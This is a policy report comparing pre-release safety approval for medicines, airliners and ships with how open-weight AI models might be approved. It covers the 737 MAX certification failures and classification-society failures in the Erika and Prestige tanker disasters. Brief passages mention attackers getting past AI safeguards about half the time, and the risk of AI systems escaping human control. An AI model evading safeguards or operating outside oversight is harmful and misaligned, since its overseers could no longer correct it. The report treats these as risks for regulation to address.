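# Safety approval before release: aviation, shipping and nuclear materials, and whether the model fits open-weight AI

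## What approval before release means, and what an open-weight model is

Ex-ante approval means that a product may not be released, or an activity begun, until an authority has judged it safe enough. Governments require it for airliners, ships, nuclear materials and medicines, among other things. Since 2023 some legislators, researchers and heads of AI companies have wanted it for the most capable AI models too, often using aviation as the example to follow. Open-weight models are the hard case because their developers publish the trained numbers that make them work, which anyone can then download and alter. People disagree about whether these models should face stricter or lighter rules than others.

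*Certified Safe* (2024), a report that argues for approval of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time), gives a fuller definition. A firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator explicitly approves it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The experiments matter as much as the permission, because a licence that a firm obtains by filling in a form and paying a fee restricts entry but teaches nobody anything about the product. In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) accordingly give the regulator in their model the power to compel a firm to test before sale and the power to veto the product or withdraw it later.

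### The alternatives

Under liability, a firm sells what it likes and pays if a court holds it responsible for harm. Under withdrawal regulation, an agency or a judge can order an unsafe product off the market. Under disclosure duties, a firm must report what it is making or what its tests found, but it still decides whether to sell. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 took this last approach to AI. It set reporting requirements for developers of next-generation models but did not require them to get the government's permission to go ahead. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

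American drug approval grew out of a recall that came too late. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a deadly antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to recover the drug, but more than 100 people had died by the time they had the remaining 234 gallons. In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, although the FDA had only 60 days to refuse. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended that to 180 days and also required trials of whether the drug worked.

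### When approval is worth its cost

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when a rule imposed beforehand does better than a lawsuit afterwards. In the model of Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm spends an amount x on care, the probability p(x) of an accident falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society does best when the firm minimises the total of care and expected harm:

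x + p(x)h

A firm that faces only liability minimises something else:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that anyone sues, and y is what the firm owns. Suppose an accident would do $50 billion of harm, the firm is worth $5 billion, and victims have a 50% chance of tracing the harm to it. The firm will then spend on care as if the harm were $2.5 billion, a twentieth of the true figure.

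A regulator who sets a standard of care as a condition of doing business avoids both problems, since the standard binds whether or not anyone could sue or collect damages. But the regulator in Shavell's model does not know how dangerous each firm is and must set one standard for the average, so safer firms spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. Regulation is therefore better when lawsuits are unlikely, when firms could not pay, or when firms resemble one another. If firms can pay in full and victims always sue, liability alone is best. In intermediate cases, Shavell finds that the two work best together, with a lower standard than regulation would need alone. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) also considers administrative cost, and judges that practice broadly fits his analysis, with courts handling the typical tort and regulators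 directly constraining serious hazards to health and the environment.

The other reason to favour approval is that a producer usually knows more about its product than buyers do and can withhold bad news. Carpenter and colleagues offer a model that suits AI fairly well, in which the firm has a better estimate of the product's quality than the regulator, but neither knows the true quality. Because the regulator holds a veto and wants a higher standard than the firm does, the firm runs more experiments than it otherwise would. Buyers end up better informed and use more of the product. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the model omits many of the costs of approval.

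Approval before release causes delay, which varies greatly between industries. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, note that a drug takes an average of twelve years to go from pre-clinical testing to FDA approval, and a medical device three to seven, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration authorised the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests. They class aircraft certification as lenient, and suggest that the threat of liability plays a more systematic role in aviation than strict approval does. This counts against using aviation as the strict model for AI, though the classification is rough and the paper is mostly theoretical. If the classification is right, AI rules that copied aircraft certification without the liability would be weaker than the rules for aviation.

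Requiring approval also makes it harder for new companies to enter a market. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) supports licences for AI but warns that sprawling requirements could keep a few powerful companies dominant. A cautious regulator will also sometimes refuse a safe product, and the people it would have helped may never find out.

Safety regulation can also encourage activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes and that unpredictable lawsuits deter firms whose products society would want. A safety standard fixed in advance can encourage those firms if compliance reduces or removes what they might owe later.

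Henry and colleagues model a planner who approves a product once confidence in it rises above one threshold, keeps learning while people use it, and withdraws it if confidence falls below a second, lower threshold. They recommend lenient approval when a good product would benefit society far more than it would profit the firm, because strict approval would discourage the firm from testing at all. This recommendation assumes that someone can still withdraw the product. If no one can, the planner can't act on what it learns from use, and the case for strict initial approval is stronger.

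### The five parts of an approval regime

Any approval regime has five parts. A regime from another industry can be applied to AI only to the extent that each part has a workable counterpart in AI.

- The thing approved. For a medicine this is a particular drug. For an aircraft it is mainly the design. For AI, Smith identifies three points where a licence could attach: the computing cluster, the training of a model, and its deployment.
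- The threshold it must meet. The FDA requires medical devices to be "safe and effective", while the European Union certifies only their safety, as Grennan and Town explain in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. The same device can therefore pass in one market and fail in the other with no disagreement about the facts.
- The evidence supplied. A drug company submits studies of dosing and toxicity, followed by several phases of clinical trials with thousands of patients.
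- The body that decides. This can be a public agency like the FDA, whose reviewers take six to ten months over a new drug. It can also be a private one: in the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies approve medical devices.
- The powers that remain after approval. An authority may inspect factories, watch for accidents, demand changes or order the product off the market.

### How developers make and modify a model

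Current frontier models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of connected nodes. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Together, the weights determine what the model does, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. They are stored as a computer file, which costs very little to copy compared with what it costs to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

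Most of the computing goes into pre-training. Over weeks or months, the developer runs an enormous body of text, images and other data through the network on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The usual measure of the computing used is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, so it is attractive as a legal trigger, or compute threshold. But it measures only indirectly what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 capability improvements increasingly came from work done after pre-training, and from letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it.

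Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original training cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, and say researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger ones. This technique, called distillation, needs only the stronger model's outputs, so some of a closed model's abilities can spread to other models even while its weights stay secret.

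Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests. This safeguard is part of the weights themselves. Other safeguards run outside the model, such as filters that block harmful requests and answers, or monitoring of what users do. Developers combine several safeguards because each sometimes fails. In tests that Bengio (2025) summarised in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts.

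### From closed to open release

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to models, where people usually speak only of open and closed. The table below lists the levels with their examples from the end of 2025. The entries in the last column follow from where the weights are held.

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | Example | Can the developer end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
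| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) | No outside access exists |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| Access through a programming interface | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Adapt the model on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | No |
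| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study and rerun the training, within a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) | No |
| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use | | No |

Users can reach a closed model only through servers belonging to the developer or its partners. This definition covers the second, third and fourth rows. "Open source" is a stronger term than "open-weight", though people often use it loosely. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code private, and some attach a licence that forbids certain uses. Such licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

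A developer can also proceed in stages, giving full access to auditors first, then offering the model to progressively larger groups, and publishing the weights last or never. Bengio and colleagues list this among the ways to find faults before a model is widely available. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, with riskier models held at a more restricted level. The step from the fourth row to the fifth differs from all the earlier ones because anyone who has kept a copy of the weights can go on running the model and passing it on. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the model down, but this will stop only some users, many of them casual. In 1937, the FDA could search for the bottles. Once weights are published, the fifth part of an approval regime can do very little, so almost all the protection approval gives has to come from the decision to release.

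### The harms at issue

The case for requiring approval of AI models before release rests mainly on three kinds of harm, one of which is cyberattack. A model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI.

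AI models might also help people make biological weapons. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices do this. It is still uncertain how far the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials would stop a novice.

Both harms fit Shavell's conditions for regulation well. A pandemic could cost more than any company owns. A third party would cause the harm directly and might never be identified, and Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear who should be responsible for an open-weight model that someone else has modified. But Shavell's objection to regulation also applies. Smith observes that machine learning expertise is found in industry and academia and is scarce in the US federal government, so a regulator might well set the wrong standard.

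The remaining harm is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, so their judgement does not cover models released since. Loss of control can happen without a malicious user, and it can happen before release because developers first run new models inside their own companies. Models can also be stolen before release, and Smith gives the example of a rival country stealing a newly trained model from a poorly secured computing cluster. A regime that examined models only just before publication would miss both dangers, which is why he wants requirements to start with the hardware and the training run.

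## How an aircraft design is certified

Aircraft certification, like the licensing that Smith proposes for AI, starts before the product is finished. While a new airliner is still mostly drawings, the manufacturer and the aviation authority settle which requirements it must meet. The manufacturer then spends years producing evidence that the aircraft meets them. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and, since 2003, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

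People want to copy this process mainly because flying is so safe. *Certified Safe*, which bases its proposal for AI on the FAA's procedure, cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That count leaves out the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. Foreign airlines were flying the planes, but the FAA had certified the design.

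### From drawings to a type certificate

A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States applies for certification under Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, available online in the eCFR. It submits a drawing of the aircraft from three sides and whatever preliminary data it has. The aircraft must generally meet the standards in force on the day of the application. An application for an airliner normally lasts five years. If the company needs longer, it must apply again or accept the standards of a later date, so it can't lock in old standards indefinitely.

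Those standards, most of them from Part 25 of the regulations, make up the certification basis. If the design has a novel feature that they don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for that aircraft, which must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. A regulator of fast-moving technology would probably want this power more than any other in Part 21, since it allows the regulator to act on one product without first rewriting the general rule. The drawback is that the regulator can keep relying on special conditions instead of updating the general rule. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), its revision of the Part 25 rules, the FAA acknowledged that it had been using special conditions to cover new flight-control technology because its regulations did not adequately address it.

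EASA's *Aircraft certification* explains that the company must also propose how it will demonstrate compliance with each requirement, and that EASA decides how closely to be involved. The demonstration is the longest phase. Engineers analyse and simulate the structure, engines, controls and electrical systems, and run ground tests for hazards such as bird strikes and metal fatigue. EASA's experts review documents and watch some of the tests, focusing on the areas where they think the risk is greater.

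In both systems the burden of proof is on the manufacturer. Under the US rules in the eCFR, the manufacturer must show that it meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it showed this, and sign a statement certifying that it has complied. The FAA may make any inspection or test it considers necessary. Unless the FAA agrees otherwise, the manufacturer may not alter the aircraft between finishing its own checks and presenting it for the FAA's tests, so the FAA tests the same aircraft the manufacturer checked.

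Before the official flight tests, the company must finish the required ground tests and submit a report signed by its test pilot. It must then fly the aircraft for at least 300 hours if it has a new type of turbine engine, or 150 hours otherwise, to give reasonable assurance that everything works reliably. If the test pilot is unwilling to make a required flight, testing stops until the company has fixed the problem. A few hundred hours of flying will expose a design that handles badly or often breaks down, but that is far too little to measure the risk of a failure that might happen once in a billion hours, so evidence on rare failures has to come mostly from analysis.

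The FAA must then find that the design meets the requirements, or that something else compensates for any it doesn't meet, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. If so, the applicant is entitled to a type certificate, which covers the operating limitations as well as the design. An aircraft that is safe within certain speeds, weights and weather is approved only for those conditions.

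### The factory, the fleet and later changes

Because a sound design can still be built badly, the manufacturer also needs a production certificate, normally within six months of the type certificate. To get one, it must set up a quality system covering suppliers, manufacturing processes and inspection. It flight-tests each aircraft it assembles, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can enter service.

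An accident in January 2024 shows why the factory needs its own approval. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that secured it in the approved design. The FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s the next day and then limited how many 737s Boeing could build each month.

Once an aircraft is in service, manufacturers must report certain failures and defects within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred, according to the eCFR. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or change every affected aircraft. If the design has to change, the certificate holder must submit a correction for approval and make the details available to all operators. In the worst cases, the FAA prohibits flight. The type certificate has no expiry date, but the FAA can suspend or revoke it. These measures work because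 each aircraft is a large object with a registration number and a known operator. There is no comparable register of people who have downloaded an open-weight model.

Part 21 also covers modifications, which are relevant to any product that outsiders can alter. Anyone other than the certificate holder who makes a major change to a certified design must apply for a supplemental type certificate and show that the altered product still meets the applicable rules. A change that requires a substantially complete new investigation means applying for a new certificate. When the original manufacturer makes a smaller change, the affected areas must usually meet current standards, except where the change is not significant or where compliance would be impractical or add little to safety.

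The FAA certified the 737 MAX as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967. It let Boeing keep an older system for alerting the crew to faults, although a new design would have needed a modern one. This weakens the contrast Henry and colleagues draw with drug approval, because they compare a new drug with the latest version of an old aeroplane.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

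The main safety rule for an airliner's systems is section 25.1309, which requires that the worse a failure would be, the rarer it must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes acceptable ways to comply, divides failures into five classes. The limits in the table are orders of magnitude for the average probability of a failure per flight hour. The last column gives the matching level in DO-178C, the industry's software standard.

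| Class of failure | Typical effect | Most often it may happen, per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
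| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The last of these limits has become famous, and its origin is surprisingly rough. British officials worked it out while certifying Concorde. In the 1960s they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated that a tenth of those came from the design of the aircraft's systems. System failures should therefore cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. The officials then found that adding up the probability of every hazard on the aircraft was onerous and somewhat impractical. So they assumed that an airliner has at most a hundred different system failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

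10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The European advisory text *AMJ25.1309 Change15* has the same starting points and attributes the rate of one per million hours to historical evidence, but the figure of a hundred failure conditions is an assumption. If a modern airliner had a thousand such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause one catastrophe per million hours, the rate the British officials attributed to all causes together.

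A limit of one in a billion per flight hour can still allow disasters when thousands of aircraft fly for decades. Suppose a manufacturer sells 4,000 airliners and each flies 75,000 hours, for a total of 300 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit would have roughly a one in four chance of ever happening, and a hundred such conditions would produce about 30 disasters. The FAA does not treat the limit as a target accident rate. It keeps the limit because safety in service has been acceptable, which it attributes to the way engineers design systems as well as to the numbers.

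The most important engineering principle is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, for instance when it agrees that a failure is so physically implausible that it will never happen. To meet this requirement, designers use duplicate systems, and analysts spend much of their time checking that the duplicates are independent. Two hydraulic lines give little protection if they run side by side past an engine that might burst. Analysts also work out what would happen if each component broke, and they trace each possible disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The FAA doesn't rely on calculation alone, and it won't accept a probability of one in a billion as proof that a failure is impossible if experience shows it can happen.

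Hidden failures are a particular problem because a backup that has stopped working unnoticed gives no protection. The FAA's circular includes an example in which one of two parts has a 1 in 4 million chance of failing during a flight of two and a half hours. The other can fail unnoticed for up to 1,000 hours, and has a 1 in 250 chance of having already failed. The design fails the test despite an apparently acceptable one in a billion chance of both failures together, because the FAA now wants the chance of the hidden failure to be no more than 1 in 1,000. It also wants the aircraft to keep a reasonable margin of safety after the hidden failure.

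This test became part of the US rules only in 2024. The FAA acknowledged that, until then, its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure plus one other could cause a catastrophe. An advisory group had recommended consistent rules in 2010, and EASA had adopted them in January 2020. The US revision also addressed recommendations about jammed flight controls that accident investigators had made in 1999. Changing the general standard can therefore take decades, although Part 21 lets the FAA act quickly on one aircraft.

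Deriving a similar figure for AI would require an accident rate, the share of accidents attributable to the model, and a reasonably complete list of the ways the model could cause disaster. The estimate would also have to account for people who cause harm on purpose. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes applying the aviation approach to AI, but acknowledges that the approach treats failures as natural, random events. Attacks are not random, because an attacker tries one request after another until something works. The method therefore suits AI accidents better than cyberattacks or biological weapons.

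### Software and machine learning

Probabilities per hour don't work well for software either, because code does not wear out. An error in it appears only when the right conditions arise. DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, therefore requires more thorough work where an error could be more serious. At level A, where an error could be catastrophic, a developer must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at level D. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. At level A they must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, so tests that only run each line of code are not enough.

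Levy and Perl write that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178C. That may well be right, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. In the 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong. DO-178C gives good assurance that engineers have built the software as specified, but the level of care it requires depends on how dangerous they thought a failure would be, and it doesn't correct that judgment if it is wrong.

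Neural networks fit this scheme badly because nobody writes their weights from a list of requirements, so no line of code can be traced back to a requirement such as "do not descend towards another aircraft". Researchers have proved exact safety properties for ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system that uses small neural networks. But Levy and Perl report that such proofs become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons and require full access to the weights. An authority examining an open-weight model would have that access, but the network would be far too large for the method.

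European work on certifying neural networks in airborne systems has moved beyond research but has not reached routine approval. EUROCAE, a body that writes aviation standards, has a working group with EASA on how to verify and certify these networks, but Levy and Perl still class the existing results as early attempts. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which concentrate on systems that assist people or work alongside them. Authorities are therefore starting with small networks that do a defined job under a pilot's supervision. A general-purpose model with no fixed job is much harder to certify.

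### Delegation and the 737 MAX

No aviation authority has enough engineers to check every calculation for an airliner, so authorities rely on the manufacturers. In Europe, a company must first win approval as a design organisation by showing that it has the right procedures, competencies and resources, according to EASA's *From idea to the sky*. EASA then supervises the organisation as well as the product. American law goes further and lets the FAA delegate some of its own work. Under Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than anyone in government could, but they depend on Boeing for their salaries and careers.

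The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS used one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, two classes below catastrophic. The ban on single points of failure applies only to catastrophic failures, so the rating let Boeing rely on one sensor. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The House transportation committee, which investigated the crashes, found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator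 in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's simulator tests also did not reproduce the several alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at once in the cockpit.

During development, Boeing also increased the amount MCAS could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to as much as 2.5 degrees, and extended the system from high speeds to low speeds as well. An international panel of regulators reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not kept its certification documents up to date with these changes, and that FAA staff did not know enough about MCAS to judge for themselves whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. In an agreement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the expansion to low speeds. As a result, airline manuals and training materials did not mention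 MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that told pilots how to respond. The following month its analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the design. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

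The FAA decided how closely to examine MCAS based on Boeing's account of how dangerous it was, and that account was wrong. Delegation alone was not to blame, because the FAA would have needed Boeing's expertise under any arrangement. A regulator of frontier models would be in a similar position, and probably a worse one, because it would depend on developers to explain systems they don't fully understand themselves.

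Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA approves each of their employees who acts on the FAA's behalf, and the Act forbids companies to put undue pressure on these employees. Another section led to changes in the advisory material on system safety. The FAA now emphasises there that applicants should clearly document the points on which the MCAS assessment went wrong: technical details, failure modes and the time pilots need to respond.

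The results so far are mixed. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its workforce viewed the company's safety culture very differently. By then, the FAA had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. It returned part of that job to Boeing in September 2025. The FAA still delegates certification work to manufacturers because there is nobody else to do it.

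### When one country accepts another's approval

An airliner may cross a dozen borders in a week, so it would be impractical for each country to certify it again. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, countries must recognise an airworthiness certificate from the country where the aircraft is registered if the requirements behind it meet or exceed the international minimum standards. Article 38 lets a country depart from those standards if it promptly notifies the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets them. This notice is meant to make departures visible.

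Article 33 allows visits by foreign aircraft, but it does not oblige a country to register aircraft of a foreign design. Most authorities check the design before allowing registration, a process called validation. Under the rules in the eCFR, the FAA may issue a type certificate for an imported design if the United States has a suitable agreement with the exporting country and that country's authority certifies that the design meets either US requirements or its own requirements plus any the FAA adds to reach an equivalent level of safety. EASA has similar agreements and often works in parallel with the FAA and Transport Canada, so a manufacturer doesn't have to wait for one approval before seeking the next.

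Small differences between US and European standards can be expensive. Where they differ, a manufacturer that wants both approvals must meet both sets or obtain an exemption or an equivalent finding. When the FAA proposed its new system-safety rules, almost every organisation that commented asked it to bring them closer to Europe's. It did, though some differences remain.

An agreement with another country doesn't ensure safety if that country's inspectors are incompetent, so regulators are audited too. ICAO has audited national authorities since 1999, and the FAA has its own programme to assess whether a country supervises its airlines to international standards. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in 2023. This gives governments a reason to fund their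 regulators properly, because their countries' airlines lose business if they don't.

The 737 MAX strained a central part of the system, other authorities' habit of trusting the FAA. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, while the FAA still maintained that there was no basis for doing so. When the FAA later cleared the aircraft to return to service, other authorities did not simply follow.

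| Authority | Grounded | Cleared to return | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 | Design changes and new pilot training; Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | As in the United States, but crews may silence a false stall warning and, at first, could not use the autopilot for certain high-precision approaches |
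| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 | As in the United States, but crews may disable a false stall warning; additional training |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | New MCAS software that compares both sensors, rerouted wiring, simulator training |

All four authorities reviewed the same aircraft and much the same evidence, yet the first and last clearances came more than a year apart. Part of the delay in China may have been political, since its relations with Washington were poor. The European and Canadian conditions look more like differences of engineering judgement. EASA carried out its own review of the flight controls and its own test flights, which would have been largely unnecessary under the usual arrangements. Recognition saves work only while the importing authority trusts the exporting authority's review.

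Governments can also use recognition as leverage in trade disputes. In January 2026 President Trump complained that Canada was refusing to certify several business jets made by Gulfstream, an American company. He announced that the United States would decertify Canadian-built aircraft until Canada gave way, and threatened a 50% tariff on them. American regional airlines fly hundreds of Canadian-built jets, and officials soon indicated that he did not mean aircraft already in operation. Trump's announcement did not identify any fault in the Canadian designs. Article 33 and the technical agreements under it can do little to stop a government that is willing to withdraw a safety approval to win a trade dispute.

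## How ships are approved and inspected

Ships, like airliners, cross borders, and countries accept one another's certificates for both. But the government that certifies a ship usually leaves the technical work to a private company, which the shipowner chooses and pays. Governments have tried to make up for this by letting inspectors board foreign ships in port and hold them there until the owners fix what is wrong.

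### From drawings to trade

The private companies are called classification societies. They go back to 1760, when marine insurers who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to assess the ships that owners wanted them to insure. The insurers graded each hull with a letter and later its equipment with a number, which is where the expression "A1" comes from. Today a ship either meets a society's rules or it doesn't. More than 50 organisations offer some form of classification, but the members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) cover over 90% of the world's cargo tonnage, according to IACS's *Classification societies* (2022).

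For a new ship, the society's engineers first check the plans against its rules on the strength of the hull and the reliability of the engines, steering and power supply. Its surveyors then visit the shipyard during construction and the factories that make the steel, engines and generators, and attend the sea trials. If they are satisfied, the society issues a class certificate for that ship alone, unlike an aircraft type certificate, which covers all aircraft of the same design.

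The certificate confirms only that the ship complies with the society's rules. IACS stresses that the certificate is not a warranty of safety or seaworthiness, because the society has no control over the ship's crewing, operation or maintenance. The rules also generally don't cover crew size or lifesaving equipment.

Two treaties cover much of what remains. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which governments first agreed after the loss of the *Titanic*, covers construction, fire protection, lifeboats, radio and navigation. MARPOL covers pollution. A large cargo ship on international voyages must carry statutory certificates under both. SOLAS also requires the hull to meet the rules of a recognised classification society or an equivalent national standard, so the societies' private rules have become part of the law.

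Class and statutory certificates normally last five years, provided the ship passes its surveys during that time. According to IMO's *Harmonized System of Survey and Certification (HSSC)*, a 1988 conference began to align the surveys under the different treaties. The table shows the class surveys, which follow the same cycle.

| Survey | Timing | What the surveyors do |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Every year | Examine the ship generally and watch some tests, over a few hours to a few days |
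| Intermediate | About halfway through the five years | Examine it more closely; some ships must go into dry dock or have their steel measured with ultrasound |
| Renewal | Every five years | Examine the hull and machinery extensively, usually out of the water, for up to several weeks |

Surveys become more rigorous as the ship ages, but annual surveys cover only a sample of the structure. Between surveys, the classification society relies on the owner to report damage.

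### Who makes the rules and who pays

Governments negotiate the treaties at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency. The IMO can't inspect ships or punish owners. The flag state, the country where the owner has registered the ship, is responsible for both and issues the statutory certificates. Most flag states authorise classification societies to do the surveys for them, and many also let the societies issue the certificates. A surveyor can therefore check a ship against the society's own rules and a government's rules on the same visit.

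The insurers of 1760 could lose money if they misjudged a ship, whereas a modern classification society is paid by the owner of the ship it judges. IACS calls the societies independent because they have no commercial interest in building, owning or operating ships, but it doesn't mention the fees when it makes this claim. An owner who dislikes a surveyor's demands can move to another society or register the ship in another country, since many countries accept foreign-owned ships and compete for them on cost and convenience. A strict society or registry therefore risks losing business to a laxer one.

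A reputation for strictness also has commercial value, because insurers, banks and companies with cargo to ship prefer well-regarded societies. Much of the system depends on whether this outweighs the pressure towards leniency for a given owner. A safety evaluator that an AI developer chose and paid would be in a similar position, but nobody would have three centuries of insurance claims with which to compare evaluators' judgement.

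### The Erika and the Prestige

For the owners of old tankers in the 1990s, the pressure to save money was often stronger. On 12 December 1999 the *Erika*, a Maltese-registered tanker built in 1975, broke in two in a storm off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. In 1998 its owner had moved it from one leading classification society, Bureau Veritas, to another, Italy's RINA.

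French investigators concluded that corrosion had weakened the hull until it collapsed. RINA had carried out a five-year survey in 1998. Less than a month before the ship sank, a RINA surveyor noticed corrosion but left the closer examination until January. Port inspectors had also boarded the ship several times in its last years, and oil companies had vetted it, but none of these checks prevented the voyage. In 2008 a Paris court convicted the owner, the manager, the oil company Total and RINA over the pollution. It found that RINA had been careless in renewing the ship's certificates.

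The *Prestige*, built in 1976, began taking on water off north-western Spain on 13 November 2002. Spain refused it shelter and ordered it out to sea, where it broke up six days later. It released about 63,000 tonnes of oil. Neither its flag state, the Bahamas, nor its classification society, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), had a poor reputation. ABS had completed a five-yearly survey in China in 2001, during major steel repairs, and an annual survey six months before the accident. European port inspectors had not examined the ship since 1999. The Bahamas' inquiry traced the flooding to a structural failure in the ship's side, but people still dispute how far the ship's condition and Spain's order each contributed to the disaster.

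Spain sued ABS in New York for at least a billion dollars. In 2012 an American appeals court ruled against Spain because it lacked evidence that ABS had been reckless. That same year, France's highest court upheld RINA's conviction. A society that certified a bad ship could be treated very differently depending on the court, so liability was an unreliable check on its work.

The European Union responded with several rounds of legislation. It sped up the phase-out of single-hulled tankers, and after the *Prestige* it banned them from carrying heavy oil to or from its ports. IMO then shortened its own phase-out timetable. The EU also created the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), which inspects the classification societies. Under a 2009 regulation, the European Commission can fine a society or withdraw its recognition. When a ship changes societies, the old society must pass on the ship's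 full history, and the new one may not issue certificates until the owner has dealt with any overdue surveys and repairs. According to ABS (2026), European law also requires recognised societies to follow IMO's survey guidelines, which are otherwise voluntary.

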